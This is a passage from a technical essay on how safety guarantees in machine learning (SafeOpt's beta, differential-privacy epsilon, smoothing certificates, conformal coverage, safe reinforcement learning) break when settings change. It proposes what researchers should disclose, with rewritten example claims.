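Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly publish a series on the robustness of neural networks. The first part (ISO/IEC, 2021) is an overview without binding requirements. The second (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically. Developers who follow it must define the network's domain, the set of inputs it should handle, by clear attributes such as a minimum face size in pixels. They must also state the stability property they want to prove. According to the standard, a proof about one test image does not extend to other images.

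A third part, on statistical methods, is still a draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), and the vote on it closed in April 2026. The draft would require developers to set thresholds for acceptable behavior and justify them in the documentation. It recommends a new statistical check when a network moves to hardware with different numerical precision. Such a check could catch a drop in accuracy, but it could easily miss the false certificates that Voráček and Hein built from rounding errors, because those involve specially chosen inputs.

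The draft also lets developers set a threshold during development, after seeing the network's baseline performance. This is reasonable for an engineering target, but it becomes a problem if they then use the same data to show that the network meets the threshold. Choosing alpha after seeing the prediction sets creates the same problem.

SafeOpt falls outside these documents because it uses a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. An engineer who followed them anyway would document the range of gains, the safety limit and the reason for that limit, but could still omit beta, which is a setting of the method that produces the evidence rather than a limit on the machine's behavior. The same gap could affect a smoothed classifier, which the series does cover. A developer could define the images and attacks correctly and still cite certificates from a method that changes sigma for every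 image.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have long written them. Many use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby also ask writers to record reasons a claim might be false, called defeaters, and any doubts that remain.

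The imaginary paper's main claim would be that no trial in a run crosses the safety limit. The author would support it with SafeOpt's theorem and would have to list the theorem's assumptions: a norm below B, a fixed kernel, well-behaved noise, and a beta at least as large as the formula requires. The author could not defend the last assumption, because a beta of 2 is too small at the usual failure probabilities of 1% or 5%, even if B is zero. A reviewer could therefore identify the step where the argument fails before anyone runs the machine.

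The author could rely on test results instead, but a single safe run cannot rule out a failure rate of 95%. The author would have to make a weaker claim, for example that SafeOpt moved cautiously on this machine with these settings.

A safety case still depends on people who are willing to find fault with it. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that those responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. People who trust a beta of 2 because earlier trials went well reason in a similar way.

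### One number in differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics, or train a model, without revealing much about any one person. Its guarantee also depends on one number, epsilon (ε). Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 8.9 million when ε is 16.

Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy to collect data from its customers' devices, but it did not say which ε it used. Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined the software and reported the values in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). Each submitted record had an ε of 1 or 2, but a device could send several records a day, for a daily total of up to 16 across four kinds of data. This limit reset every day, so the total could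 reach 480 after 30 days.

Apple disputed how the researchers had added up the privacy losses. It has since published its settings, including an ε of 4 for emoji use with one submission a day. Outsiders no longer have to reverse-engineer the software to find these numbers, but a daily limit still lets the total privacy loss grow indefinitely.

For *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose Your Epsilons!* (2019), Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed practitioners and found no agreement on how to choose ε. They proposed a public register in which organizations would record their choices and reasons. Disclosure has since become more common, though the proposal may not be the cause. The US Census Bureau published a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 data used to draw voting districts, and the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines keeps a public list of deployments and the settings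 that organizations have chosen to publish.

Even a published ε can be too low if it leaves out tuning. Suppose a company trains a model ten times with different settings, each time with an ε of 1, and releases the best result. Say a single run does badly with probability 20% if Alice's record is in the data and 7.4% if it is not, which is about the largest ratio an ε of 1 allows. The best of the ten runs is bad only if all ten are. This is very unlikely in either case, but it is about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely with Alice's record as without it. The ε for the whole search is therefore 10.

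In 2018, Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar found a way to search that loses less privacy. The program picks a setting at random for each run and stops after each run with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, it still makes ten runs on average. They proved that the ε for the whole search is at most three times that of one run. In the example, the factor of 22,000 falls to about 3, because the search may well stop after a single bad run whether or not Alice's record is in the data. Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke extended the result in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) and showed that tuning can leak private information even when the final training run is private.

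*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide by Natalia Ponomareva, Hussein Hazimeh and colleagues, departs from earlier reporting advice by asking authors to state whether their guarantee covers only the final training run or the tuning as well.

The US standards agency, NIST, saw a similar need among buyers of privacy software. A vendor may promise that nobody can re-identify a person in a database, but customers have trouble judging that promise without standards. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) sets out the agency's current advice, which became final in March 2025 after a draft in December 2023. It arranges the questions a buyer should ask in a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top. The unit of privacy is what the guarantee protects, such as one record or one person. In Apple's case, ε was 1 or 2 for one unit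 and 16 a day for another. Lower levels of the pyramid cover things like whether the software is correct and how the organization collects and protects the data. Vendors don't have to follow the guidelines.

This precedent has an important limit, because SafeOpt's beta does not work like ε. A high ε weakens a guarantee without making it false, so anyone who knows ε knows how much the organization has promised. The same is true of alpha and delta. Beta is a condition of SafeOpt's guarantee, not a measure of its strength, so readers could learn almost nothing from a register entry of "beta = 2" without the norm bound, the kernel and the noise settings.

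### Certificates and what users take them to mean

Cullen and colleagues argue that practitioners have no comparable criteria for robustness certificates, and that current certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They worry that a company with a "certified" model will see no need for other protection. A certificate can also help an attacker, because it shows where a search for harmful changes would be pointless. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see the certified radius.

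A buyer would also struggle to interpret the radius. A radius of 2 might enclose every other image in one dataset and none in another. The radius's meaning also depends on how the attacker changes the image. A smoothing certificate covers changes up to a given overall size, but an attacker might change every pixel value by the same small amount. Cullen and colleagues find the largest change per value that the certificate then covers by dividing the radius by the square root of the number of values. A radius of 1.55 covers about 7 steps on the 0–255 scale for a CIFAR-10 image, but only about one step for an ImageNet image. The certificate may not cover a rotation of the image at all.

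They want researchers to compare methods on memory, computing time and data that resemble real uses. An annual competition for network verifiers already compares running times and success rates on shared hardware, but it leaves out randomized smoothing. They also recommend following OpenDP, an open software project for differential privacy whose reviewers check both code and proofs. Such a review might well have caught the methods that changed sigma from image to image.

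Cullen and colleagues answer two objections in their paper. The first is that a partial defense is better than none. They agree, but think the word "guarantee" will make users complacent. The second is that these are research tools for experts, who know the limits. They reply that experts pass results on to managers and customers who don't know them. Both replies are plausible, but the paper offers no evidence about what users of certified models believe. Cullen and colleagues suggest studying this, as privacy researchers have begun to do.

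### Conformal prediction in medicine

Two critiques from 2025 raise the same concern about medical software. Kladny and colleagues focus on hospitals that calibrate once, on few examples. They ask for reporting practices that make clear what is and is not guaranteed for a deployed predictor. Their criticism does not generally apply to Learn-then-Test and similar methods, whose guarantees do not average over calibration sets.

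Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested other conclusions a doctor might wrongly draw. When they trained tumor detectors on tissue images from three clinics and tested them on images from two others, coverage fell below the target. It also fell when they changed how common tumors were in the test data, a change practitioners may overlook because the images themselves look the same. In both cases the calibration and test data were no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee was void. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage.

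In tests on seven skin conditions, overall coverage met the target, but the prediction sets contained the right label more often than promised for harmless moles and less often for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The guarantee held but could still mislead, because the theorem promises coverage only on average across patients.

Mehrtens and colleagues also found published studies in which researchers kept only the predictions with a single label, believing that conformal prediction made these more accurate. Conformal prediction gives no guarantee for that subset. With only two possible diagnoses, a predictor could even reach 90% coverage by listing both for 90% of patients and only the wrong one for the rest.

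Both groups accept that the theorem is correct, and most of their complaints have remedies. A hospital can calibrate separately for each disease or group of patients, or use Learn-then-Test to select predictions with a guaranteed accuracy. These remedies need more labeled data, which may not exist for rare diseases, and Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether such data would be better used to train the classifier.

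Kladny and colleagues may be too pessimistic in writing that the formula for the chance of drawing a bad calibration set becomes useful only with very large sets. For a target of 90%, the chance of coverage below 85% under this formula is 11% with 50 examples and about 1.5% with 200. A hospital that wants similar confidence in at least 88% coverage would need about 1,000 examples. A supplier could report these figures next to the 90%.

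## What a safety claim should disclose about changed settings

Even when a paper includes a completed conference checklist, readers must work out for themselves whether its theorems cover its experiments. For example, the checklist in *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) has a "yes" for the question about assumptions and proofs, and lists two lemmas, two theorems and a corollary.

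### Six things to report

Readers need six pieces of information to do this.

1. The safety event, its probability, and whether that probability refers to one trial, a whole run, or an average over calibration sets or machines. A hospital that reads "90% coverage" needs to know that its own calibration set may give less.
2. Every setting that the theorem restricts, with the required value next to the value used. A beta of 2 looks reasonable on its own, but not next to the 14 that the formula can require for a function with a norm of 10.
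3. The data that determined each setting, and when. With a conformal score function, this decides whether the guarantee holds.
4. The number of candidates in the search, and the violations that the search caused. The number of candidates determines how much coverage a proof can still promise. A paper that leaves out the search's violations may omit most of the unsafe steps behind its final policy.
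5. The assumptions that someone checked, how they did it, and the assumptions that nobody can check. A noise limit may come from a sensor's data sheet, but a norm bound has no such source.
6. The measured violations, the number of independent runs, and a confidence interval. S.S. Explorer with a fixed beta had violations in 29 of 425 simulated runs, or 6.8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is about 5% to 10%, and it applies only to the terrains in the test.

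Researchers sometimes limit one safety quantity in training and make a claim about another. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a humanoid robot and a drone. They wanted to limit the probability that a robot is unsafe at any point in an episode, but learning tended to stall when they used this limit directly, so they limited the expected discounted cost instead and proved how the two are related. Without discounting, if the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.01, the probability of any unsafe step is at most 1%. With discounting, late unsafe steps count for less, so the bound on the probability is weaker. Over the humanoid's 500-step episodes, a discount factor of 0.99 would make the bound 30 times as large, so a nominal 1% would guarantee only that the probability is at most 30%.

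A safety theorem can be meaningless if no one checks its assumptions. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) criticizes papers that assume a safe controller exists and then prove that the system is safe. Kim points out that this assumption would make even a vehicle with limited brakes "safe" while it is touching a wall and moving toward it at the speed of light. Kim recommends that authors specify exactly which states they claim are safe, call a safety function a "candidate" until someone has verified it, and check that the machine is strong enough to do what the theorem requires.

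Kim also points out that some demonstrations use robots modeled as standing still when they get no command. Even a simple distance rule keeps such a robot from hitting a fixed obstacle. It therefore helps to report how an ordinary method did on the same task, because if that method had no violations either, the test is little evidence for the safe method.

Other parts of the list also have published precedents. Cullen and colleagues want researchers to present certificates as "constrained assurances" that apply to particular attacks, limits and data. Stenger and colleagues offer guidelines on baselines, metrics and statistics for comparing optimization methods. In the privacy field, *How to DP-fy ML* asks authors to account for tuning. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) reports that researchers often ignore the privacy loss from tuning.

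The side-by-side comparison of required and used values and the count of violations over the whole search are inferences from the proofs and experiments, not taken from these proposals. The three levels and the rewritten claims below are also inferences from the proofs and experiments.

### Three levels of claim

| Level | When it applies | What the author can claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theorem applies | Every setting meets its requirement, and there is evidence for every assumption | The full guarantee, with its assumptions | A conformal score tuned on a separate data split |
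| The theorem applies with a stated loss | Another proof covers the changed method and gives a weaker but still useful number | The weaker guarantee | One of 100 preset scores, chosen on 1,000 calibration examples |
| The theorem does not apply | No proof gives a useful number for what the program did | Only the test results | SafeOpt with a beta of 2 |

An author can find the right level in five steps.

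1. Name the theorem and list its conditions, including any deadline for choosing a setting.
2. Compare each condition with what the program did in the runs behind the claim.
3. Write down the evidence for each assumption about the machine or the data. An expert's judgment counts if the author explains its basis, but "as in earlier work" does not.
4. If every condition holds and every assumption has evidence, claim the full guarantee.
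5. If not, look for a theorem that covers the changed method. If its own conditions hold and it rules out something that could otherwise happen, claim that weaker guarantee. Otherwise, report only the test results.

The last step excludes uninformative bounds, such as SPIBB's with a threshold of 10, and losses that someone has measured but not proved. The 0.04-point loss from temperature scaling on ImageNet is good evidence, but it comes from one classifier and one image dataset.

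A paper can make claims at more than one level. SpeedCP has the full conformal guarantee when users tune it on separate data. Liu and colleagues tuned it on the calibration data, so their experiments support only an empirical claim. The known bound for tuning continuous settings gives no usable number.

The robot experiments by Mestres and colleagues also belong to the empirical level. Their safety theorem requires a minimum number of episodes before each policy update, and this minimum grows with the size of the network. Suppose the network has 100,000 parameters, training takes 1,000 updates, and the failure probability for the whole of training is 5%. If each estimate lies between −1 and 1 and the allowed sampling error is 0.1, the theorem requires about 460 million episodes per update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet this requirement and that standard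 shortcuts in their code bias the estimates by amounts they cannot bound tightly.

LoSBO's trial on a car is harder to classify. A fuller explanation of the slope limits could support the full guarantee, but the false measurements during the trial probably rule that guarantee out.

### Four claims, before and after

The SafeOpt example uses figures from the quadrotor trial. The test results in the other three are invented.

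The claim "SafeOpt tuned the controller while guaranteeing safety" should be replaced with a disclosure like this: "SafeOpt tuned two gains in 30 test flights, none of which used unsafe gains. 'Unsafe' means a cost more than 5% above the starting controller's, not a crash. We set beta to 2 and chose the lengthscales by hand. For a failure probability of 1%, the safety theorem requires beta to be at least 3.03 plus an unknown bound on the function's norm, so it does not cover this trial. The 30 flights count as one run, which cannot rule out a failure rate of 95%."

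Only the researchers can report how many other settings they tried. Fiedler and colleagues argue that someone who finds a working constant by trial and error has in effect built a different algorithm, because SafeOpt is meant for problems that allow no tuning phase. They describe SafeOpt with a constant copied from earlier work as a form of "cautious" optimization. In the title of a paper that uses SafeOpt this way, "cautious" would fit better than "safe".

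Suppose a paper tunes its score function and then claims, "Our prediction sets contain the correct label with probability at least 90%." A version that discloses the tuning would read, "We chose one of 100 preset score functions using the same 1,000 examples that set the threshold, so the usual 90% guarantee does not apply. If the examples are independent, coverage is still at least 83.9% on average over calibration sets. On 2,000 new examples, our sets contained the correct label 1,790 times, or 89.5% (95% interval: 88.1% to 90.8%)."

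The guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 83.9%. The measured coverage is probably more useful to a hospital than this guarantee, because it describes the one calibration set the hospital will use. The hospital could also restore the 90% guarantee by recalibrating the chosen score on the 2,000 new examples, but it would then need other data to measure coverage.

Zeng and colleagues conclude from their bound that users can tune RAPS, a popular score with two settings, without a separate data set. With 500 combinations of settings and 1,000 examples, the bound allows a loss of up to 6.7 percentage points. The paper should state this number, because only some users could accept such a loss.

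A paper might claim, "We choose the best noise level for each image and certify larger radii than earlier methods." The claim should disclose that attacked images also get their own noise levels, while the formula for the radius assumes that the original and the attacked image get the same noise. It should therefore call the radii estimates, not certificates. It can still include test results. For example, if 500 images were attacked within their estimated radii and no label changed, the paper can report that the failure rate for this type of attack is below 0.6% with 95% confidence.

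A paper can disclose this problem in one sentence of its abstract. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) state in the abstract of *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* that a data-dependent classifier "does not directly enjoy sound certification", so they propose a version with a memory.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) offers a repair that needs no memory. It uses two smoothed classifiers. The first picks a noise level for the image from a short list, and the second labels the image using that noise level. The first classifier always runs at the same fixed noise level, so ordinary smoothing gives a radius within which its choice cannot change. Every attacked image within that radius gets the same noise level as the original, as the theorem for the label requires. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, so if the choice of noise level is certified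 up to 0.8 and the label up to 1.2, the certificate covers 0.8.

The error probabilities of the two certificates add up. A user who wants at most 0.1% in total can allow 0.05% for each. With a sigma of 0.5 and 100,000 copies, this lowers the largest possible radius only from 1.91 to 1.89. Labeling an image takes about 60% more computation than with ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 16% to 20% more images than earlier methods with varying noise at radii between 0.5 and 1. If both classifiers also used the noise procedure that prevents rounding errors, the authors could make a claim with a full guarantee:

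> After the repair, we certify both the noise level and the label, and report the smaller of the two radii. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false.

The claim about Constrained Policy Optimization has no comparable repair.

> Before: CPO satisfies the safety constraint throughout training.
>
> After: We used CPO to train ten policies with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode on average. CPO's theorem assumes exact updates, which our code only approximates. Even with exact updates, the theorem allows policies to exceed the limit, so we claim no guarantee. Three of the ten final policies exceeded the limit (30%; 95% interval: 7% to 65%), and the worst averaged 33 unsafe steps per episode. Training the ten policies caused 3 million unsafe steps in simulation, and the search for settings caused another 8 million.

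It would also help to report the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step. Mestres and colleagues plot this share throughout training, over five seeds. On a humanoid squatting task, CPO was less safe and performed worse than their method. Ordinary PPO with a penalty for unsafe behavior did about as well as their method, but only with the right penalty weight, which they could not have known in advance.

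### Objections and replies

Most of these disclosures take little space. Mestres and colleagues describe the gap between their theory and their experiments in about 150 words, and each of the rewritten claims is shorter than that. An author can honestly report a result from one run instead of 299, as long as the paper says it was one. Record keeping takes more effort, because someone has to log settings and violations from the first trial onward. A laboratory that did not do this can write "unknown", which is more informative than leaving the question out.

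Authors may also fear that reviewers will punish them for admitting that a theorem does not apply. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, but reviewers may not comply. While disclosure is voluntary, candid authors are at a disadvantage to those who use the same settings and say nothing. A compulsory checklist question would reduce that disadvantage: "Do the experiments meet the conditions of each theorem, and if not, which conditions fail?" Authors who use a beta of 2 would then have to admit that a condition fails or give an answer that any reader could show to be wrong.

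A third worry is that readers will ignore a caveat, which is likely when it is far from the claim. Mestres and colleagues mention the gap in their introduction and discuss it after their results, but their abstract describes the theorem and then the robots without mentioning it. Authors can make a caveat harder to miss by putting it in the same sentence as the claim, as in "no violations in one run, with no guarantee".

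Guidelines can encourage the same mistake. Kladny and colleagues cite FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for medical AI, which requires models to provide calibrated uncertainty estimates. A supplier might try to meet this requirement with a conformal predictor calibrated on ten examples, unless the guideline also required suppliers to report that number. There is little direct evidence about how readers respond to better explanations. Cullen and colleagues cite privacy research suggesting that explaining how a protection works can make users more confident in it. If so, a clear account of a weak guarantee could reassure people more than it should, and researchers would have to test the wording on readers.

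Even if nobody can state the norm bound, and authors therefore cannot report the required beta, they can still calculate the largest norm bound for which their beta would be valid. Fiedler and colleagues mention a 2022 paper by Sukhija and colleagues that used a beta of 4. With a failure probability of 1%, the noise term is at least 3.03 before any data arrive, which leaves at most 0.97 for the norm bound. The score could then never differ from the model's initial guess by more than about one prior standard deviation, and an engineer may well know that this is false. The noise term also grows with the data. If the noise is a tenth of the prior standard deviation, two measurements far apart raise the term to 4.3, and a beta of 4 is then too small even for a norm bound of zero.
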